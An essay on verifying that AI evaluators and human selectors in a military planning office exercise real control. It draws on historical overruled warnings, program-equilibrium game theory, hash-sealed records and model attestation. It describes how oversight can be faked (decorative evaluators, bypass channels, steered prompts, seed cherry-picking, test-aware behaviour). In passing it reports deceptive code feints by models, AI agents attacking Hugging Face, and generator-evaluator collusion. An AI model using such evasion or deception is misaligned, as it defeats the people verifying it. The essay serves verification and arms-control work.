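A planning office could easily give one of its evaluators a vote like Luxembourg's without meaning to. Suppose a plan needs 12 points to pass, and each evaluator gives all its points or none. The evaluators for fuel, air cover and timing have four points each, two others have two each, and the evaluator that checks plans against the laws of war has one. The other evaluators' points always add up to an even number, so the legal evaluator's point can never raise a plan from 11 to 12. The office could truthfully tell a visitor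 that its legal evaluator votes on every plan, even though that vote never changes the result.

An inspector who has the scoring rule can work this out on paper by checking every combination of the other verdicts. The inspector should ask for all the rules in use, since an office may score urgent plans differently from routine ones.

### A veto over a single plan

A selector who can block any plan has far more power than Luxembourg had, but may still have little influence over what happens. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes on public spending, such as school budgets. An official proposes one budget, and if the voters reject it, a fallback set by law applies. The official wants to spend as much as possible and faces no competing proposals, so the official does best by proposing the largest budget that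 a majority would still prefer to the fallback.

The same reasoning applies to a selector if we place plans on a scale by how much force they use. The selector's ideal, a modest escort for the ferries, is at 0. Doing nothing, which would abandon the route, is at −6, and the generator's preferred plan, a large naval deployment, is at 10. The selector likes a plan less the further it is from 0 in either direction. If the generator offers 10, she refuses, because doing nothing is closer to her ideal. If it offers 5.9, she accepts. Her veto lowers the outcome from 10 to 5.9, but she is hardly better off than if she had refused.

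Now suppose a second, independent generator offers a plan at 1. The selector adopts it, and the outcome moves by almost five points, although her formal authority hasn't changed. If the second generator were a copy of the first and offered a plan at 5.8, it would give her almost no more choice than she had before.

The selector's control also depends on what happens if she refuses every plan. If doing nothing were at −2, the most a single generator could get would be just under 2. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that most voters may be better off when officials can raise some tax without asking them. If every tax needs approval, a "no" vote means no spending at all, and officials can use that threat to win a large budget. Similarly, a standing order to send two patrol boats with the ferries whenever the selector refuses every plan would increase her control, even though nobody asks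 her to approve the boats. An inspector should find out what happened after requests that ended without a plan, because that was the selector's real alternative.

A committee can lose even more control if someone brings it one proposal after another. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one person makes all the proposals and fits each to the results of earlier votes. On many kinds of issue, that person gets their favourite outcome from any starting point, even if the voters think ahead. This requires several voters who want different things, so that different majorities can support different steps. A single selector with steady preferences would reject any step that took her further from her ideal. So if the planning office's three selectors voted as a committee on a series of amendments, they could have less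 control than one of them would have alone.

The selector who sees only the 5.9 plan passes the test of changing one verdict, since her refusal would leave the ferries without an escort. She can stop the plan but has little control over its contents. An inspector therefore has to ask both whether her refusal would stop an order and whether she could have chosen a substantially different one.

### Three warnings that did not prevail

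The Soviet General Staff in 1979, Japan's Total War Research Institute in 1941 and the devil's-advocate unit of Israeli military intelligence in 2023 could give advice but had no right to forbid anything. They were therefore not decorative in the strict sense, which applies only to bodies with formal authority. Their histories are still useful to an inspector, because identifying a decorative body takes evidence similar to that needed to tell whether leaders considered a warning and overruled it or would have ignored it whatever it contained.

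The General Staff, which planned operations for the Soviet armed forces, opposed the invasion of Afghanistan. On 10 December 1979 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told the General Staff's chief, Nikolai Ogarkov, to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 troops. According to *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU*, Ogarkov called the idea "reckless" and said that so few troops could not stabilise the country. Ustinov asked whether he was going to teach the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and told him that his only duty was to carry out orders.

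Ogarkov tried again that day in the office of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. He warned that the invasion would turn the Islamic world against the Soviet Union, and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told him, "Stick to military affairs!" The exchange appears in *Summary of a meeting on Afghanistan* (Lyakhovskiy, 1999). Ogarkov's colleague Valentin Varennikov recounted it to Lyakhovskiy afterwards; it doesn't come from minutes.

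Soviet officers had an obvious motive to say later that they had opposed the disastrous war in Afghanistan. The CIA's *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan* cautions that most of the participants' accounts have a point of view, but it finds ample, credible testimony that most professional military planners opposed intervening.

Ogarkov probably spoke too late. By the CIA's account, Andropov, Ustinov and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did most of the planning among themselves, and two combat battalions had already reached the Bagram air base near Kabul by the day Ogarkov received his instructions. But Lyakhovskiy reports that the meeting in Brezhnev's office ended without a final decision, which came two days later. The leaders therefore heard and overruled a clear objection from their most senior planner before they formally committed themselves. In their recorded replies,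 however, Ustinov and Andropov addressed his right to raise the question and did not answer his military reasoning.

Similar objections had prevailed nine months earlier. On 17 March 1979, after Afghan troops mutinied in Herat, Politburo members agreed that they must not lose Afghanistan and discussed sending soldiers. The next day Andropov and Gromyko argued against it, because the army would be fighting the Afghan people. The CIA history infers that they had talked privately in between and had probably seen new assessments.

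The situation had also changed by December, so we can't conclude that the leaders had just stopped listening. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, points out that in October Hafizullah Amin murdered his predecessor as Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, and then received the acting head of the American embassy.

Some Politburo members had a more decorative role than the General Staff did. Nine signatures on the handwritten resolution approving the invasion are dated 12 December. Other members signed on 25 and 26 December, when Soviet aircraft were already flying troops in, so they were approving an operation that had begun. According to Lyakhovskiy, every member knew how the others would receive any disagreement with Brezhnev.

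Even a timely signature could mean little if the request hid its real purpose. On 6 December the Politburo approved a request to send about 500 soldiers to guard Amin's residence. The CIA history concludes that this request was a cover for bringing in troops to overthrow him. Amin died on 27 December when Soviet forces stormed the residence. Any Politburo member who believed the stated purpose had approved troops to protect Amin when they were being sent to overthrow him.

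American intelligence saw much of the military preparation, including divisions mobilising near the border and fuel stocks at the crossings, but not the argument in Moscow. Its analysts thought a large invasion unlikely because they judged that it would be a military quagmire and would damage relations with the West. The Soviet planners reasoned in much the same way. If Moscow had let an American inspector read the General Staff's objections on 10 December, the inspector would have found honest and competent criticism, and might well have gone home reassured two weeks before the troops went in.

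Japan's Total War Research Institute, a government school for promising officials and officers, had a more elaborate decision structure but less connection to real decisions. In 1941 its members played the cabinet of an imaginary "Blue Country". *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War*, the institute's own account of the August session, lists the cabinet's decisions, including one to delay a conciliatory proposal from a country called A, apparently the United States. By the end of August the institute had concluded that Japan would lose a war with the United States, according to *Momentum to War* (2026) on the history blog Friar Musings, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

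The exercise record is marked secret and restricted to the institute's director, secretary and staff. Later accounts describe the members presenting their results to the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, and his cabinet, so ministers may well have heard the conclusion. But no decision depended on it. The ministers argued about war elsewhere. On 12 October, for instance, Konoe discussed the advantages and disadvantages of war at his private home with the army, navy and foreign ministers and the head of the planning board, according to JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical records.

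Intelligence staff in the War Ministry and the Army General Staff had reached similar estimates, as Friar Musings notes, so the leaders would have had much the same warning without the institute. The leaders may also have been asking a different question, which was whether the opening campaign in the south could succeed. In late October a conference of government and military leaders judged that it could, which was compatible with losing a long war afterwards.

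Outsiders could not have seen the exercise at the time. Its record later became evidence in a war crimes trial, and Cultural Japan lists it as *Court Exh. No. 871*. An inspector admitted in August 1941 would have found a cabinet, a written record of its decisions and a forecast that later proved correct. The inspector would have had to trace the real army's and navy's orders back to their source to discover that the mock cabinet had issued none of them.

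Israel's devil's-advocate unit is the closest of the three to a permanent evaluator, but the evidence about it is the weakest. Israeli military intelligence set it up after the surprise attack of 1973 to argue against prevailing assessments, and it could send its papers directly to senior decision-makers. In 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Hamas, which governed Gaza, did not want a major war. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli press later reported that the head of the unit had given written warnings in the weeks before the attack.

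We can't tell from those reports whether commanders considered the warnings and disagreed, or had stopped paying attention to the unit. Finding out would require the papers themselves, a list of who read them, and any replies. The unit was publicly known, so a foreign observer could have counted it as a safeguard without learning whether anyone listened to it. When a unit's job is to disagree, its readers also know that it would probably have objected whatever the evidence, so they learn less from its objection than from the same objection by an analyst who usually agrees with them.

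A planning record could supply much of the evidence that is missing in these cases. Advice had a chance of changing the decision if it arrived before ships or troops moved, if the reply addressed its reasons, and if similar advice had changed decisions before. One overruled warning doesn't prove that an evaluator lacks influence, because leaders may have good reasons to reject sound advice. Selectors who never departed from the evaluators' ranking would raise the suspicion that the evaluators were choosing the plans and the humans were only signing them.

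### Five conditions

Evaluators and selectors have real authority over what a state does only if their "no" stops a plan. Ogarkov could object, but he still had to prepare the invasion. In the planning office, a rejected plan should go no further unless someone with the declared right to overrule the rejection does so on the record. An evaluator whose score is only one part of a total may be unable to stop any plan.

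To have a real choice, a selector also needs at least two plans that would lead to substantially different actions, and a tolerable fallback if she refuses them all. Evaluators can take away her choice as easily as generators can, since they reject most plans before she sees any.

The selector's information must be independent of whoever wants the plan approved. If the generator writes the plan, the summary and the estimate of how the foreign patrol will react, she can check only whether they agree. An evaluator that works entirely from the generator's figures has the same problem, so it needs its own access to fuel stocks, charts and reports from the ships.

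People have real authority over a plan only if they can refuse it without being punished. A selector who expects a refusal to end her career will approve plans she thinks are bad, and her record will look like agreement. An AI evaluator's owners can similarly retrain or replace it whenever it rejects something the commander wants. Its verdicts might still determine which plans go ahead, but the commander controls what sort of verdicts it gives.

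Finally, orders must not be able to bypass the selectors. Suppose the selectors approve 45 orders a month, and another 15 reach the same ships by a route that the declaring state hasn't shown. The selectors decide only 75% of the orders, and the other 25% probably include the ones a rival would most want to know about. A bypass may also leave few written records. Lyakhovskiy writes that the orders to send troops into Afghanistan were all oral, partly for secrecy.

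A selector with no real choice or independent information can still stop a plan, but it controls nothing when others ignore its refusals or bypass it. An inspector should check all five conditions on the same requests, because separate checks don't show how often all five hold together. If each condition holds for 90% of requests, all five hold together for 59% if the failures are independent (0.9 to the fifth power), and for 50% if no two failures occur on the same request.

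## Agreeing what the other side may see

An inspector must see much of the planning office's work to check all five conditions on the same requests, and the declaring state has reasons to limit that access. The two governments need to agree on how much the inspector may see before anyone visits.

### Six levels of access

A chart of roles is the easiest thing to hand over. It doesn't show whether any of the five conditions is met, but it gives the inspector claims to test. It also helps a hostile reader identify people to bribe and systems to hack.

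Written rules of authority cover who can reject a plan, who can overrule a rejection, how the office adds up scores, what happens if the selector refuses every plan, and who can dismiss her. An inspector can use them to spot an evaluator whose vote never matters, like the legal evaluator with its single point, and to check whether a "no" stops a plan, at least on paper. The exceptions are the riskiest part to disclose. If plans needed within ten minutes skip the legal evaluator, a rival that wants to provoke a rash response knows to create a crisis that requires a plan within that time.

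Summary statistics describe what the office does in practice. The most useful are how often selectors passed over the evaluators' favourite plan, how long they took to choose, and how many rejections were overruled. Totals of plans passed and rejected don't help much. Comparing the total of approved orders with the ships' own logs could also reveal orders that bypassed the office. But statistics show the rival how busy the office is. If requests jump from 50 a month to 90, the rival can tell that something is coming.

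Sampled planning records let the inspector read whole decisions. They can show whether the plans that reached the selector really differed, whether an evaluator used its own fuel figures or the generator's, and whether a rejected plan later became an order. Suppose that for five of the month's 50 requests, the selector received three versions of one plan. An inspector who draws ten requests at random has a 69% chance of drawing at least one of the five. If the office picks the ten, it can leave out all five. Even a random draw won't reveal an order that bypassed the office, because that order has no planning record. Sharing records also has drawbacks, discussed below.

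In supervised tests, the inspector watches the office run its systems, for instance on a seeded plan (one with a known flaw). These tests give the most direct evidence on whether a rejection stops a plan. Feeding the generator false fuel figures would also show whether the evaluators have independent figures. However, the rival also learns which flaws the evaluators miss.

Continuous monitoring covers the office and the channels that carry its orders. It is the best way to find a bypass, and it would catch a change of evaluator the day after a visit. It also carries the greatest risk of exposing secrets, because a device that checks orders for compliance can also gather intelligence from them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a version for AI data centres, where devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and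 compare it with the declared uses. They caution that many of the technologies they discuss don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Their scheme also covers thousands of chips running for months, while a planning office may need far fewer chips.

At any level, an inspector learns little about whether selectors can refuse without punishment. Interviews and whistleblower programmes, which Baker and colleagues also propose, are better suited to this. They need no new technology, but they work only if some staff are disloyal or bad at lying.

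AI companies have already admitted outsiders on negotiated terms. In the summer of 2026, investigators working with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how AI agents at OpenAI had come to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, took no payment, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions beforehand, and OpenAI could redact the report. Two rival states could copy most of this arrangement, although OpenAI, unlike them, was not showing its transcripts to an enemy. Fixed questions would limit what visitors look for, and working on the premises would limit what they take home.

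### What planning records give away

The 955 plans that the office drops each month are weak evidence of intentions, but showing them to the rival can still do damage. A politician there who wants a bigger navy needs only one rejected strike plan to argue for it. Dropped plans also contain intelligence. If one relies on a gap in the rival's radar cover on Sunday nights, the rival learns about the gap and that the other side knew of it.

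The reasons for rejecting plans are even more valuable to the rival. If it sees evaluators reject escort plans month after month for coming within three miles of its patrol, it can station a patrol boat two miles from the ferry lane and expect the frigates to stay away. Seeing this restraint should reassure the rival, but it also gives the rival an easy way to close the route.

Live records expose operations directly. Anyone who reads the ferry plan on the morning of the first sailings knows where the escorts will be. Waiting three months removes most of this danger but does very little to protect the three-mile rule, which may stay in force for years, so the criticisms shouldn't be released on the same delay as the timetable.

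The harm from disclosure also builds up over time. With a year's 12,000 plans and the verdicts on them, a rival could train a model to predict what the evaluators will reject, and nobody could take that knowledge back. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the copy problem, in which whoever shares information loses control over its later use. They also describe a bundling problem. Someone who shows a doorman their driving licence to prove their age reveals everything else on the card, but the doorman wouldn't trust a date of birth cut out of it. Similarly, records that show an inspector that a critic's rejection stopped a plan also reveal the plan's ships, places and dates.

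### When it helps to be readable

Being predictable can also be an advantage. Game theorists study players who hand their decisions to computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. If neither player could gain by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced.

Suppose two states must each choose whether to hold their ships back or advance. If both hold back, each scores 2. If only one advances, it scores 3 and the other scores −1. If both advance, each scores 0. When neither can see the other's plans, each scores more by advancing whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 0 rather than −1), so both advance and score 0.

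Now suppose each state submits a readable program that holds back only if the other program is identical to it. Both hold back and get 2, and a state that switches programs gets at most 0. This works but breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program is enough to stop the other from holding back.

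*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies sturdier programs. One type advances unless it can prove, within some length limit, that its opponent will hold back. A second type holds back unless it can prove that its opponent will advance. Two programs of the first type hold back against each other, while two copies of the second type advance, even though the second type sounds friendlier.

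When Critch and colleagues put such puzzles to about 100 computer scientists, roughly 95% guessed wrong. Most expected each program to get stuck proving things about the other's proofs. In fact, two proof-demanding programs both hold back if the limit on proof length is generous enough. If there were a short proof that both will hold back, both programs would find it and hold back, so the statement would be true. By a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, for proofs of limited length, being able to prove that conditional is enough to prove that both will hold back. For two programs that give the benefit of the doubt, the same reasoning produces a proof that both will advance.

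Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the two types meet. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled it with a computer-checked proof: the proof-demanding program advances and the trusting one holds back. In the game above, the payoffs (declaring state first) are therefore:

| | Rival demands proof | Rival gives the benefit of the doubt |
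|---|---|---|
| **Declaring state demands proof** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **Declaring state gives the benefit of the doubt** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Demanding proof is better in both columns. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt this kind of policy before revealing their inner workings. They also draft a "cooperative affidavit", a signed statement with inspection records attached, in which two institutions declare that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. The affidavit has no means of enforcement and its argument is circular, but the theorem suggests that a circular argument of this kind can be sound. It is a conjecture that this would work for institutions made of people.

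A one-sided display doesn't produce mutual restraint in this game. If the declaring state can't read the rival, it can't make its own restraint depend on the rival's, and the rival does best by advancing. The result changes if the rival is afraid rather than greedy and would get only 1 from advancing against ships that hold back. It then prefers to hold back too, provided it can see that the other side will, and a visible commitment gets both states 2. A one-sided opening therefore calms a frightened rival but rewards a greedy one, and the declaring state may not know which it faces. It is safer to open in stages and make each stage depend on something comparable from the other side.

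Even mutual visibility doesn't guarantee a fair result. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) restates a theorem that programs that can read each other can sustain any achievable payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the worst the other could force on it. In our game, one state could always hold back while the other advances half the time. The state that holds back would average 0.5 and the other 2.5, and the first would accept this because refusing would bring it 0.

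Observing a rival is worthless if the behaviour that matters stays hidden. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both players can change what they do without changing what the other observes, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither saw anything (here, both advance). An office with a hidden bypass can do this by displaying restraint and sending the aggressive orders through the bypass. Tests have a similar weakness, since a system that can tell a test from a real request can behave well in the test and badly otherwise.

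Partial visibility can still help, but the benefit may not grow gradually. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's program a signal removed. When programs required at least 80% confidence that a partner was suitable before cooperating, no population reached full cooperation with 47% of the uncertainty removed, but every population did at 48%. With a 50% threshold, removing 14% was enough, while programs that required certainty needed a signal that removed all the uncertainty. These figures depend on the eight programs and don't carry over to states, but they suggest that a very cautious rival may not respond to the first few concessions.

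Real planning offices are harder to read than these toy programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models whether each of 239 short programs would keep cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and programs that used chance were harder to judge. In repeated games where language models wrote the programs, models told to deceive wrote feints to mislead anyone reading the code, though they gained only moderately from cooperative opponents. A planning office contains models much larger than these programs, and the people who choose its plans have no source code, so an inspector has to rely on records and tests instead of proofs.

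### Showing part of a record

Structured transparency could reduce what planning records reveal. Trask and colleagues give the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, extends the approach to arms control. His later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists the main tools, including redaction, time windows for access, query filtering, rate control and multi-party permission. Trask and colleagues warn that privacy is in tension with verification. In a planning office, each of these tools could help hide an evaluator that is only for show.

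The office can redact ship names, positions and the exact distance in the three-mile rule. But if it also blacks out the plans and the reasons for rejecting them, an inspector can't tell 19 fillers from 19 serious alternatives. Replacing details with consistent labels is better than deleting them. An inspector who reads that Evaluator B rejected Plan 7 for bringing Ship K too close to a foreign vessel can still follow Plan 7 through the record.

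Delayed access protects operations, but it also gives a dishonest office three months to add criticisms that it never made at the time. The office should therefore deposit a tamper-evident seal of each record on the day of the decision, even if the inspector reads the record much later.

With a query filter, the inspector puts questions to software that answers only the permitted kinds. It might report how often selectors refused the top-ranked plan but not which ports the plans involved. The definitions used in the answers can conceal a decorative evaluator. The answer to "How many plans did the evaluators reject?" includes the filler plans, and a total for "routine requests" may leave out every request that matters. The filter also has to refuse some questions that are harmless on their own, because their answers can be combined. An inspector who asks how many escort plans the office adopted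 from 1 to 14 June, and then from 1 to 15 June, learns how many it adopted on the 15th. This gives the declaring state a plausible excuse for refusing awkward questions too.

A rate limit of, say, ten records a month makes it harder for the rival to train a model of the evaluators, but it also means the inspector will miss most of the rare, dangerous requests. If there are 50 requests a month and one involves the use of force, a random draw of ten will include that request only 20% of the time, though the chance of seeing at least one such request over a year is 93%. Drawing separately from requests that involve force would help more than raising the limit. The office must not know in advance which records will be drawn, or it will run a proper process for only those ten.

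Multi-party permission means that nobody can open a record alone. The declaring state could therefore withhold exactly the records that show an evaluator was overruled. If the state is allowed to refuse requests, the inspector should count each refused request as unchecked and not accept a substitute record. If the inspector draws ten records and the state refuses two, the inspector can make a claim about only the other eight.

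Software could also read the full records and report only agreed findings. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) argues that such methods let small actors audit information they can't see. But the rival then has to trust the software, and the declaring state has to trust it not to leak anything else. This is a form of what Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem, in which the overseer must also be overseen.

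### What redaction may not remove

The two states should agree on a minimum before the first record changes hands, because afterwards any dispute over a blacked-out line will look like evidence of cheating. For every request drawn, a reasonable minimum would be:

- a label for every candidate plan, which stays the same from proposal to order, with its level of force on an agreed scale;
- each verdict, with its time, the evaluator's software version or the selector's role, and where the supporting figures came from;
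- the type of reason for each rejection, chosen from an agreed list that separates "would not work" from "uses too much force";
- any decision to overrule a verdict, and the rule that allowed it;
- which plans reached the selector, how long she had, and what she chose;
- the label of the resulting order, or a statement that there was none and what happened instead.

This leaves out ships, places and exact thresholds. It would show that a plan rejected at 10:05 became an order at 10:20, and that all three plans given to the selector used the same level of force. The rival could still work out roughly where the declaring state's limits are from a long run of plans rejected for "too much force".

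Someone also has to say whether the redactions matter. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage risks by the AI developer Anthropic, it read the unredacted text and described the redactions made for the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A planning office would need a similar statement from someone who had read the whole record. The declaring state won't give the rival's officers that access, and the rival won't believe the declaring state's officers, so a small team from a third country would probably have to do the job.

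### Giving the evaluators more authority

The declaring state could also offer to change the office instead of revealing more of it. The easiest change is to tell the inspectors before replacing an evaluator's software or removing a selector from her post, and to explain why. This discloses nothing about operations, and it makes it harder to punish an evaluator or selector quietly for rejecting a plan.

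A stronger term would make the execution system reject any order that lacks digital signatures from both the evaluator and the selector. A refusal by either would then stop the plan automatically, and a bypass would need a second set of communications. The signatures would give little assurance if the commander held the evaluator's key, and officers could still give orders by voice, as the Soviet command did in 1979. The declaring state would also worry about breakdowns, and if wrecking one server room could keep its ships in port, that room would be an obvious first target for the rival. The state would therefore need an emergency override, perhaps by two senior officers together, with each use reported to the inspectors after a month. An attacker could also use the override, but would either leave a trace or have to build another system.

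In a related proposal for AI chips, Baker and colleagues say that if a verification device could also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. No one appears to have published a proposal to apply this idea to military orders.

The boldest term would let the rival choose one of the evaluators. Such an evaluator is unlikely to share the generator's blind spots or collude with it. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about collusion, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more, which is a problem when one is supposed to check the other. The generator should therefore know as little as possible about how this evaluator works.

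But a rival that supplies the evaluator will know a great deal about it, including which plans it rejects. The rival might also build it to reject every sound defence, or to send the plans back to the rival. The declaring state could reduce these risks by running the evaluator on an isolated machine and choosing it from a list of models that both sides had examined, much as Baker and colleagues suggest vetting monitoring devices. No one seems to have published a proposal for this term in war planning, either. A government is unlikely to give such an evaluator a veto, but it might let the evaluator send a plan back to the selector once, with written reasons she has to answer. Ogarkov had no such right to an answer when he objected to invading Afghanistan in 1979.

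## Checking that the declared system produced the decisions

An inspector can learn from the agreed labels, times and verdicts how the declaring state describes its decisions, but the description may be false. The office may have written the criticisms weeks after the ships sailed, or used a different model from the one it declared. Or the record and the model may both be genuine, but the ships take their orders from somewhere else.

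### A sealed record of each attack

The debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, has produced a detailed proposal for checking human control through records. The same drone can be remotely controlled or autonomous depending on its software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expected armed forces to refuse such an intrusive search. They therefore proposed checking after each attack that a human had ordered it. Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that even a clean inspection result would not stay reliable for long, because the army could upload a different version of the software after the inspectors left.

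In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the state keeps a full record of the attack but doesn't hand any of it over at the time. The record includes the video and other data the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands the console received, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A device at the console stores only a hash of the record and the time of the command to attack. They call the device a glass box because everyone knows its hardware and software.

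A hash is a short code that a public formula computes from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used formula, the code has 64 characters however large the file is. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to construct another file with the same code. Someone who holds the code can therefore check later whether a file is the original, without having seen it before.

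A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the launch or shot and stores the time along with a hash of the weapon's data. Right after the attack, the console sends its hash and time stamp to the weapon's box. If the console's time stamp is later than the shot, the command can't have caused it. If the weapon's box never received the console's hash, there is no evidence that the console and weapon were in contact.

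Inspectors from a treaty organisation would visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the codes. A spy who stole all the codes would have only meaningless strings. To check an attack later, the organisation would ask the state for the record, compute its hash and compare it with the stored code. Altmann proposes choosing attacks to check at random or because something looked wrong, such as a reaction too fast for a human. The organisation would wait until the record no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year.

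Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. But the boxes need development and testing, and he acknowledges that researchers have not yet systematically studied how a state might cheat. He also suggests that states could use sealed records as a confidence-building measure before they have a treaty, if a trusted intermediary held the codes. Washington and Beijing could try this without first agreeing on a ban.

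### Sealing a planning record

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for single attacks, but it could be extended to a planning office. In the ferry example, a glass box would store a hash of the goal when an officer enters it at 09:00. When the generators finish, it would store a hash of the 20 plans together with the goal's hash. The evaluators' verdicts, the selector's choice and the resulting order would each get a hash that also covers the previous one. If anyone later rewrote the goal, the hashes recomputed from that step onward would no longer match those in the box.

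The order to the escort ships would include the last code. A second box on each ship would store that code, the time it arrived and the time the ship left port. If the selector chose a plan at 10:40 and the frigate had sailed at 10:10, her choice didn't cause it to sail. If the frigate sailed without receiving any code, the inspector would ask who had ordered it to leave.

A choice between three plans or none has only four possible values, so a rival could hash all four and see which one matches. The office should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keep that number with the record. It should also hash each field separately, because otherwise redacting a ship's name would make the whole record fail the check.

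A dishonest office might seal two versions of a decision, one in which the selector approves and one in which she refuses, and later produce the more convenient one. To prevent this, the box should number its entries and the office should have to account for every number. If inspectors collect the codes only every three months, they can confirm that a record existed by the collection day, but must rely on the box's clock for anything more precise. Sending them a code each evening would let them confirm that a record existed by the end of the day it was made. One code can cover all of the day's entries, so it needn't reveal how many there were.

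With these precautions, a matching record shows that nobody has altered it since the box stored its code, and that the steps were recorded in a particular order. It doesn't show that anyone thought about the decision, because an office whose commander settles everything in advance could still pass every check. Gubrud and Altmann saw a similar gap in weapons control and also proposed a standard for what a commander must know before attacking.

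Hashes also don't show that the record is complete. A gap in the numbering would reveal a deleted entry, but not a plan that someone agreed by telephone and never recorded.

### Which model wrote the plan

A sealed record may name version 3 of an evaluator when the office used a more permissive version. Arms inspectors have often been able to check a declaration with a physical measurement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutron emissions to tell the banned SS-20 from the similar-looking SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that no comparable test exists for whether an AI system will cause harm. Determining which model produced a text is a narrower and easier problem, and inspectors could approach it in two ways.

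One is attestation, in which a chip signs a report identifying the software running on it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this to an AI system that helps judge grant applications, a job much like an evaluator's. The inspector sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine's processor hashes the software it loaded at launch, combines the hash with that number, and signs both with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. Because the random number is new each time, the office can't reuse an old report. If the approved software also checks the model's hash before loading the model, the report covers the model too.

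The technology is already on sale and slows chips only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown on Nvidia's AI chips of under 7% for a small language model and near zero for a larger one. In April 2026, Ansari judged in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that attestation strong enough for a treaty still required research and development, partly because it didn't yet work across several AI chips at once, which large models require. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described a system that also protects the links between chips.

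A more serious weakness is that the declaring state owns the machines. According to the survey, manufacturers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack. This suits a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but a military laboratory can take a chip apart. The inspector also has to trust the manufacturer, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust a signature that depends on a company in the other country. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find.

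The other approach is to run the declared model again on the same input and compare the results. These can differ even when the model is the same, because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding them in a different order can slightly change the result and, occasionally, the next word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even though it was set to choose the most likely word each time.

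Karvonen and colleagues make the comparison reliable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The checker feeds the finished text through the model to find which token (a word or part of a word) it would have produced at each point. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a heavily compressed copy of itself within 300 tokens. Small changes in settings took thousands of tokens to detect, and with one model they were hard to detect when the two sides used different hardware.

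The method pools evidence from many tokens, so it is better at catching a substituted model than a single altered word, such as a "reject" changed to "pass". Exact reproduction would catch both. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a checker can predict a model's output bit for bit on four types of Nvidia chip. The checker must know the model, the software, the hardware set-up and how many requests the machine was processing together, so a planning office would have to log all of these with each plan.

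An office can cheat even if rerunning the generator reproduces the recorded plan exactly. If someone writes a prompt instructing the generator to recommend a strike at dawn, the rerun will still confirm that the declared model made that recommendation. The sealed record must therefore include the entire input. An office could also run the generator 100 times with different seeds and keep only the plans the commander liked, and each plan would still match when rerun. Deriving the seed from a number that the inspector supplies would prevent this.

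The inspector also needs somewhere to rerun the model, since the declaring state won't hand over its evaluators. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show, without revealing the model, that it produced the text. But by figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take weeks. The practical alternative is a computing centre that both states trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "a tall order". In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, still judged the technical tools unready for deployment. The office could start logging seeds and settings now, so that inspectors can rerun old decisions once a trusted centre exists.

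### A second planning system

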